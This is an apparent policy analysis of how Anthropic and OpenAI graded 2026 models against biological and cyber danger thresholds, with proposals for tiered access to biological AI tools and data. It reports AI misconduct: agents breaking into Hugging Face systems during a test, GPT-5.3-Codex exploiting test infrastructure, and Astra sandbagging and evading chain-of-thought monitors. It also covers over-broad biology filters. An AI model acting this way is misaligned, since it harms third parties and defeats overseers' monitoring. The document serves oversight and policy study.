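A model reaches CB-1, which covers non-novel weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of such a background.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic describes the test as whether a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists, and still get from designing an agent to deploying it, including validation, formulation and dissemination.

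A model therefore meets CB-1 if it provides significant help, but meets CB-2 only if it can replace a specialist. This difference makes Anthropic's two conclusions consistent. Anthropic believes Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on a novel biological weapon and materially improve their chances of success, but such a team may still need its specialist.

The definition leaves a large gap, though. A model could raise a team's chance of success from 10% to 30%, tripling the danger from that team, and still not cross CB-2 if the team would fail without its specialist.

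### The evidence on known weapons

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for CB-1 using automated tests it had used before. The model scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert average of 22.1%. It scored 77% and 91% on the two long virology tasks, on which Anthropic considers scores above 80% notable. In the DNA-screening test, it produced workable designs that got past at least one screening method for two of ten pathogens, short of the ten required for even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern.

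The 77% score was lower than those of two earlier models, Mythos Preview (81%) and Opus 4.7 (82%). Anthropic doubts that the model is less capable and attributes the drop to shorter answers, which skip small steps that earn marks. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean the score no longer tracks the ability it is supposed to measure.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview included a trial of how much the model helped people write virology protocols. The June card has no such trial. By then Anthropic had little need of one to decide whether Mythos 5 met the CB-1 threshold, because it had not ruled out that weaker models met it and would have needed compelling evidence to treat Mythos 5 differently.

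### Testing what experts gain

Most of the new work concerned experts. For the trials with people, Anthropic generally used an earlier version of the model that lacked the training to refuse harmful requests. That version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dangerous biology tasks, but Anthropic thinks this happened too rarely to affect its conclusions.

| Test | Who took it | Who judged it | Result |
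|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack scenarios | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models | The teams and outside specialists | Teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps; every plan had critical gaps |
| Novel chemical agents | Seven PhD chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Outside specialists | Moderate uplift overall |
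| Red-teaming | Specialists from Anthropic, Deloitte and elsewhere | The same specialists | Two biologists rated the model as good as a knowledgeable specialist or better |
| Crop-disease exercise | Six PhD biologists, each paired with a language-model expert | Independent specialists | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| RNA design | The model alone, compared with 57 people | Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company | Average above the 75th percentile of the people |
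| Virus-shell prediction | The model alone | Dyno's measurements | Best of the Claude models tested |

The crop-disease exercise was the strongest evidence for CB-2. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three teams included a plant disease specialist, and two of those specialists were world-leading experts in closely related work. The other three teams relied on general microbiologists. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

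Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish that. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Anthropic also reports no teams working without the model, so the specialists' normal advantage on this task is unknown. The result still matters because anyone who thought specialist knowledge remained decisive would have expected the specialists to win.

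The virus-shell test used a harmless virus that carries gene therapies. Models had to predict which of 1,000 altered shells would assemble properly. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had beaten Anthropic's benchmark, the performance of a specialised protein model, so the company learned little from a pass. It learned more by giving the models training data from a different type of the virus. Earlier models did worse with these data than without them, while Mythos 5 did about as well either way. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

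### Whether the verdict fits the definition

After outside experts graded the exercises, Anthropic's own specialists wrote up the evidence and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic says Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 mainly because it rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new and because it showed poor strategic judgement. It accepted whatever framing a user gave it, and sometimes carried out plans in which it had already found flaws. Ideas and judgement are much of what a team would want from a world-leading specialist, so these weaknesses support Anthropic's conclusion.

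Some of Anthropic's other reasons fit the CB-2 definition less well. The company gives less weight to the test results because getting the best from a model still takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and repeated attempts. That is a good reason to doubt that a novice could use Mythos 5 effectively, but the well-resourced team in the definition could supply all three. The team could also check the model's arithmetic and citations, which red-teamers found unreliable.

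Anthropic also concedes that the model may now be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas". If a team lacks the expertise for only one stage of a project and the model can do that stage, the team can finish the project even if the model is mediocre at everything else. Anthropic doesn't name the areas, and naming them would tell attackers where the model is most useful.

Finally, Anthropic could not test the biological designs in a laboratory. It treats this as a limitation alongside the model's weaknesses, but untested designs may or may not work. The lack of testing therefore makes the verdict less certain, but doesn't make it less likely that the model crossed the CB-2 threshold. "Not crossed" is a reasonable best estimate, though Anthropic calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

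### What each release withholds

Fable 5 kept the ASL-3 filters against help with known weapons and added a broader set covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI models, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. If one of the new filters is triggered in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers using the standard API get a refusal unless they set up a substitute model. Anthropic reported at launch that over 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model.

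Fable 5 at first handed off most biology and chemistry requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, called the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad. Anthropic defended the approach by saying that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the filters, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 could now explain a patient's laboratory results, for instance, but still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Legitimate work in these fields can look dangerous. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

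The August change brought Fable 5 closer to a scheme from Marshall and colleagues that sorts biology questions into three sets. Models would refuse questions on a very small set of catastrophic topics for all ordinary users, answer dual-use questions only for verified scientists, and always answer the rest. At launch, Fable 5 withheld answers to much of the third set.

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. These partners got the model without its cybersecurity filters. Anthropic planned a separate programme for a small number of researchers from life-science organisations, who would get the model with its cybersecurity filters but without its biology and chemistry filters. Neither programme offers the fully unprotected model that Anthropic assessed against CB-2.

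Anthropic consulted the US government about widening access, but did not say at launch what an applicant would have to prove. It later said it was setting up the biology programme with the government and had enrolled the first participants. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals in the field access to Mythos and other models with looser biology filters. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, describes the programme as invite-only.

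Nobody could use Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July, for reasons unrelated to biology. The US government had learned of a way round the cybersecurity filters and barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it could not check nationality in real time. Fortune (2026) also reported that the order arose from fears that people could get round the model's guardrails.

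### Different burdens of proof

In 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower capability threshold. It still takes this precautionary approach to CB-1, and wrote that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

Anthropic did not apply the same rule to CB-2. It placed the model "near the border" of the threshold and described its assessment of the risk as significantly uncertain. A developer that required the threshold to be ruled out would have treated such a model as having crossed it, but Anthropic went with its best estimate.

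The wording of CB-2 makes this choice especially important, because the team must be able to complete every stage. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a team using the model could manage each of four stages (design, validation, formulation and dissemination). If the stages are independent, the evaluator can be only about 66% sure that the team could manage all of them (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). An evaluator who required 90% confidence to declare the threshold crossed would not declare it, but one who required 90% confidence that it had not been crossed would have only about 34%.

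Anthropic had earlier tried to rule out the higher level, and its August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 has a section headed "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, describes the new version as putting less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk.

Anthropic still took precautions without the designation. It said it gave Fable 5 broad biology filters because of concern about novel weapons, so the lack of a designation makes little practical difference to ordinary customers. It matters more for theft, because CB-2 is about actors such as well-resourced states. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security, although it thought that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected model, for instance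 by stealing the weights. It did not believe that states were making this a priority, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

Developers could make such decisions more predictable by keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as firm limits and adding warning levels between them. A developer would divide the path to a novel weapon into its main bottlenecks and decide, before testing a model, how much easier the model would have to make any one of them to trigger a particular safeguard. It would set these thresholds in quantities that a trial can measure, such as the time a task takes or how much correction an expert has to do.

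For example, a developer could promise to protect a model's weights more strongly if the model made expert planning at least five times as fast. Mythos 5 would have easily met this threshold, since the crop-disease teams took two days over plans that graders thought would need at least 40. The developer could still argue that CB-2 was some way off, but it could no longer use a missing piece of evidence to avoid adding the protection. Outsiders could check whether it had kept its promise.

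The main difficulty is measurement, because a margin fixed in advance is only as reliable as the test behind it. A result based on six teams or a grader's guess about working days could easily trigger it by accident. Tests also go out of date. A warning level of 80% on the first long virology task would have caught Mythos Preview but missed the more capable Mythos 5. The protein-model benchmark has the opposite problem, since every recent Claude model passes it.

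Bottlenecks also differ in importance. A model can remove one and barely change the chance of an attack because another remains. Warnings of this kind could restrict a lot of useful research for little gain in safety. Publishing the list of bottlenecks would also help attackers, though a developer could share the details with a government evaluator and publish only the result.

These objections are stronger against relying on a single test than against committing in advance. A developer could require two different kinds of evidence before a warning took effect, and replace a test once models became too capable for it to be useful. Google's alert threshold already serves as one intermediate level. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 show that a company may act in the gap without having promised to, but it remains free to decide how much to do and when to stop.

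### Later models and a gap in the filters

Anthropic returned to the question in a Risk Report published on 14 August. According to a news item on Webull, an online brokerage, it again did not conclude that its models could replace the scarce experts. It rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company had also made its threshold definitions more detailed. Verdicts from before and after such a change need to be compared with care, because redefining a threshold can change which side of it a model falls on.

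The report also disclosed a failure at the lower level. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with them, and April 2026. Contractors therefore used models in the stricter tier for almost a year without one of its main safeguards. Anthropic said it had fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse.

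On 1 September the company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. It judged that the new model did not cross CB-2 either. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Mythos 5.1 is available only through the trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The model that answers blocked questions has changed too. In July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which it considered better at scientific reasoning than Opus 4.8 but no more capable overall than Fable 5. By August, Opus 5 was answering the biology questions that Fable 5 blocked, though Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology. The filters withhold only the difference in ability between the two models, so each improvement in the substitute gives the public more of the ability Anthropic set out to restrict, unless the substitute's filters tighten as well.

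## Cyber designations in 2026, when real incidents followed

Anthropic could not tell whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work, because it had no laboratory tests of them. Cyber ability is easier to check. A developer can give a model a copy of a real browser or operating system and see whether it breaks in, and the attempt harms nobody if the copy is properly isolated. In 2026 OpenAI twice moved a model up a level for its cyber ability. Between the two moves, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

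### High as a precaution

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High cyber threshold, but expected later models to cross it soon. The company then began planning as though each new model could reach the threshold.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real attacks.

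OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, less carefully called it the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026), which suggests that OpenAI had confirmed the model reached the threshold.

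OpenAI looked at past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that attackers had needed three skills. It chose a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden code | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor |
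| Working consistently | 34 challenges based on real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Running an attack from start to finish | 15 exercises in simulated networks | 8 passed | 12 passed |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. Yet the two models were only three percentage points apart on the consistency test, or about three of the 102 attempts each model made, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

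The improvement in the network exercises was larger, but a model passed an exercise if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). The 12 passes therefore show that the model could sometimes succeed, but an attacker might need it to succeed the first time. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for High but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack.

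Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High designation "a conservative deployment posture". That description seems right for the first way to qualify as High, which is automating whole operations. The second way requires only finding and exploiting flaws, and the model did better at that.

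The designation changed little for most customers. Anyone who logged in could use the advanced cyber functions, but people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber, a managed-access programme. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors also sent suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. It is unclear how much cyber capability this withheld, because a version of GPT-5.2 scored at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories of Irregular's shorter challenges, although Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software.

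### Mythos Preview and the 32-step network

Anthropic was much more restrictive two months later, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic first offered the model to nearly 50 partners through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it limited access because it thought the capabilities it had observed could "reshape cybersecurity".

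Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start in finding flaws in important software. It later invited about 150 more organisations, and estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic thus chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software would do, whereas OpenAI's February programme mainly checked who the user was.

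The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview by having it attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

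The network was an easy target in some respects, with no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model's results were still improving as AISI allowed it more computation, so a well-funded attacker might get further than the model did in the test.

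In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded on the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. This increase alone is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more of the nine almost one time in five. The second network, "Cooling Tower", provided better evidence, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had failed to complete it.

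A developer could therefore test one version of a model and give customers a noticeably stronger one under the same name. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the Glasswing partners received the stronger version of Mythos Preview, while some early comparisons used the weaker one. Those comparisons led some people to conclude that Mythos Preview was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the result AISI had reported for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic could restrict only its own model, so the head start this gave defenders would shrink as other developers caught up. Anthropic has nevertheless kept later Mythos models restricted.

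AISI was also running out of difficult tests. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter exercises on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computation. AISI planned to add active defenders to its simulated networks. Testers can also use real software that people are still trying to secure, as OpenAI did with its next model.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

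- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. A hardened system has extra protections against attack, and an exploit is a way of using a flaw to break in.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI continued testing, and 25 days later, on 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first model the company had placed at Critical. The designation was no longer precautionary, because OpenAI now claimed to have shown that the model had the ability.

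The least useful evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August, after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

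OpenAI then had Astra attack widely used, hardened software in a laboratory. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not give the model ideas or steer its research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to break out of a browser and run commands on the underlying computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which it did after another 12 hours. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

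Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also solved nine of ten multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven of the most difficult challenges.

These findings may be compatible, because OpenAI's version of the test let Astra use up to 64 helper agents and work for more than a day. They also depend on what counts as hardened. OpenAI sensibly withheld the products' names to protect people who had not yet updated them, but this means outsiders can't judge how difficult the targets were.

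The published evidence supports the second condition for Critical better than the first. Astra received a goal and broke into hardened software without guidance, but one browser and one operating system are too few to count as "many" critical systems. Even so, a working attack on the current version of a browser is much stronger evidence than anything behind the biology designations of 2025. The remaining doubt is how many other systems Astra could break into.

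### What the public received

OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it Critical. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in the company's Daybreak programme got it first, and paying customers and software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It planned to offer more of them later to approved defenders through a form of access called Daybreak Blue.

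In OpenAI's tests, access to Daybreak Blue raised the share of requests for a demonstration exploit that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. Defenders use such exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their own defences, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

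OpenAI's leaders approved a public release of the model despite its Critical designation. Following a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, they decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. These safeguards were more burdensome than February's. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

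### The incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Limits on what customers could do offered no protection, because no customer had asked for an attack.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's account includes no outside confirmation of this, but it is plausible. Developers often remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability, so a model may be least restricted during the tests meant to establish how dangerous it is.

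OpenAI's tiers require safeguards against misuse during development only for Critical models. In July, OpenAI had not yet placed any model at Critical, so none of its models required them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI had concentrated its internal monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every training run or every use of a model with tools.

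An early sign of the problem came during the February tests, when GPT-5.3-Codex twice exploited weaknesses in the testing infrastructure that were not meant to be part of the exercise. OpenAI reported this as evidence of the model's skill, and its safeguards remained directed at human attackers. By September the company was planning for both malicious users and models that take harmful actions nobody authorised.

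A similar gap occurred in biology when Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' conversations. In both cases, the developer had built a safeguard for public use but failed to apply it to some of its own work.

### What the designations and the incident changed

The incident and the Astra assessment came within weeks of each other, and OpenAI cited both as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's accounts let readers separate most of the effects of one from those of the other.

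| Event | Main changes at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, February | Monitoring of customers' cyber requests; identity checks for frequent high-risk use |
| Hugging Face incident, July | Temporary halt to research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools; two-week pause in some training; monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
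| Critical not ruled out for Astra, 7 August | Halt to Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules; stronger protection of the weights; monitoring of every use of Astra with tools |
| Astra designated Critical and released, September | Strongest cyber functions limited to a small group; monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model in public products |

The incident led OpenAI to tighten control over several models, including ones it had never considered Critical. In August, OpenAI added controls for Astra as a precaution, before it had established that the model was Critical. If the company had waited until September for proof, its staff could have kept using Astra under weaker rules for another 25 days. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

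OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for the monitored work. If an automated system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. It could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, without being detected.

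Astra behaved better than its predecessor when not told to misbehave. OpenAI built a simulation, based on the July incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. On 9 September OpenAI added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model will be reliable in other settings.

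The incident gives some support to acting early. OpenAI had begun treating its models as dangerous in February on ambiguous evidence, and five months later its agents did real damage. But this does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, since OpenAI had more capable models by July. The damage was also well short of what OpenAI counts as severe harm. The incident more directly shows that a company can be right to worry about an ability but guard against the wrong user of it.

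### Why the cyber evidence says little about biology

Astra's case does not show that precautionary designations in biology will also prove correct. OpenAI could resolve its doubts about Astra in less than a month because a successful attack on a browser is easy to verify. Anthropic never announced that it had resolved its doubts about Claude Opus 4, and even the eight-week laboratory trial with novices left the effect of AI uncertain.

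OpenAI also tested Astra for Critical ability in biology, but much less directly. The model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how changes to a human protein affect its function, or how viruses that infect bacteria evolve. OpenAI set provisional passing scores for three new tests with help from a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that choosing the scores was difficult. Astra fell short on all three, and on an older test with a harmless virus. These results suggest that it was not exceptionally good at biological design, but nobody knows how closely the scores correspond to the ability to make a weapon.

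A model with network access can also carry out a cyberattack itself, as OpenAI's agents did. In biology, a person or a machine still has to do the laboratory work. A lack of biological incidents so far could therefore mean either that models are giving dangerous help to people who have not yet managed to use it, or that models are giving very little help.

Restricting access also achieves different things in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI and Irregular reported the flaws that Astra found so that the software's makers could fix them, and Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to find and report flaws before attackers had anything comparable. A delay of a few months can therefore make software safer. People's vulnerability to a new pathogen can't be fixed as quickly, and proving that a dangerous design works would require someone to make it.

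## Tiered access to biological AI tools and data

The designations described so far concern general-purpose models from a few companies that do not release the weights. Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, such as sequences and structures, instead of ordinary text. Universities and research institutes build many of them and often publish the whole model so that other scientists can check it and build on it. A tier system for these tools has to work for laboratories with no safety staff, and it cannot restrict copies that people already have.

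### Why novice uplift is a poor test for these tools

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and Evolutionary Scale's ESM3 generates new proteins. The Evo models work on whole genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used them to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people.

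A biological tool typically returns a sequence, a structure or a score, without the explanations a chatbot gives a beginner. Its user has to know what to ask for, judge whether the result is plausible, and know how to make and test it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* notes that using and coordinating specialised models takes substantial expertise.

If a developer gave a protein-design model to novices, most would probably do no better than with the internet alone. The developer would then put the model in the lowest tier, even if a trained virologist could use it to design something that does not exist in nature. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold comes closer to covering this risk, but it concerns models that can replace a scarce expert. A protein-design model does not replace an expert, but it may do something that no expert could do by hand.

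Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three dangers in a podcast (RAND, 2026). AI could make it easier to acquire a biological weapon, help someone get round controls on materials, or enable designs not found in nature. Novice trials measure only part of the first danger, while biological tools raise the other two more directly.

However, the need for expertise may not keep novices from using biological AI tools for long. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that language-model agents can carry out initial interactions with these tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to increasingly coordinate several tools across a whole project (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026).

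General-purpose models are also starting to do the work of specialised biological tools. OpenAI claims that its GPT-6 models can design proteins using only reasoning and code, and that an internal model matched or beat specialised models on many tasks. But specialised models helped supply sequences and select candidates for the laboratory tests, so those tests don't show that a general-purpose model can design proteins without them. If one could, a tier that covered only specialised tools wouldn't apply to it.

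### Four risk levels

The most developed proposal for grading biological AI tools comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four levels by how much they could contribute to misuse. It then sets different conditions for downloading a tool and for using it through an API, which lets people send requests to a model on someone else's computer.

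| Level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein interacts with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many organisms' sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
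| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason |

From level 2 upwards, API access has the same conditions as downloads one level lower. An API host can watch for unusual requests and keep filters in place, whereas someone with the full model can use it and pass it on unobserved.

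To choose a level, a developer compares the tool with a list of misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, adapted from work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. The level can rise if the developer trained the model on new experimental data, or if the model produces working designs unlike anything on record or works across a wide range of organisms.

Carter and Butchello give no numerical cut-offs, so two careful developers could rate the same tool differently. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but recognise that many developers can't get one.

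### An ordinary tool goes through the framework

Suppose a university group has built a model that predicts which proteins a small molecule will bind to. A drug developer could use it to look for side effects. The group trained it on public sequences and structures, and it scores molecules but doesn't design them. It covers proteins from many organisms, which can raise a tool's level, but Carter and Butchello use a model of this kind as their example of level 1. The group can therefore publish everything under an ordinary open-source licence, and nobody has to register.

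A graduate student could use a level 2 model through an API without any check. To download it, she would register with a university email address, and the developer would confirm that her institution had a legitimate interest in such tools. For a level 3 download, the developer would also verify her identity by video call or government ID and look for publications or conference talks. She would complete a training module on misuse, if one existed. At level 4, the developer would look at grant documents or ask one of her colleagues about the project.

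The licences also become stricter at higher levels. At level 2 the student could share the model only with other legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 she could not share it at all. Because a licence doesn't physically stop anyone from copying a file, Carter and Butchello suggest that developers could let people use the riskiest models inside a protected system that prevents downloads.

These checks are less strict than those that synthetic DNA companies apply to risky orders, which often include a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello accept weaker checks because a tool supplies only information. The checks would stop an anonymous stranger or an automated program more reliably than a malicious scientist with a university post. Level 4 would also require a plausible project, which would make access harder for the scientist.

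A tool's level can also change after its release. Evo 2 looked much like the level 2 example until researchers turned designs from the Evo models into working viruses. Carter and Butchello treat such laboratory validation as a reason to consider a higher level. A developer that hosts a tool through an API can add checks right away, but can't add them to copies that people have already downloaded.

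### Who would run the checks

Small academic groups would struggle to maintain even a registration system, because students leave and grants end. Carter and Butchello therefore want shared platforms that host many tools and check users consistently. A funder could run one for the scientists it supports, and a journal could run one for the tools it publishes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to an access platform for its own tools.

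US national laboratories have computers, lawyers and experience vetting collaborators. But foreign scientists might not want to depend on a US government platform, and one person told Carter and Butchello that some researchers might withhold their names for fear of funding cuts or intimidation. An independent platform would avoid some of this distrust, but somebody would have to pay for computing, maintenance and staff.

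Companies already limit access to some biological AI models for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through an API, while people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of firms that sell biological design through websites and APIs without revealing the underlying models.

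The framework is voluntary. Its advice about which checks are workable is based on interviews, case studies and a workshop, and nobody has yet measured how many dangerous users those checks would stop. US government rules add little, since the July 2026 policy exempts most purely computational research.

### Grading data instead of tools

A second proposal would act earlier, on the data developers need to train a model. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name resembles that of the laboratory biosafety levels, but the scales don't correspond, so an experiment at biosafety level 3 doesn't necessarily produce level 3 data.

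| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biology | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and stability in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity and a hardware key |
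| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Advance screening, in a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England and elsewhere already study patient records this way. If scientists trained a model on the most hazardous data in such an environment, they could not take its weights away. Nobody has shown that this approach works for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power than studies of patient records.

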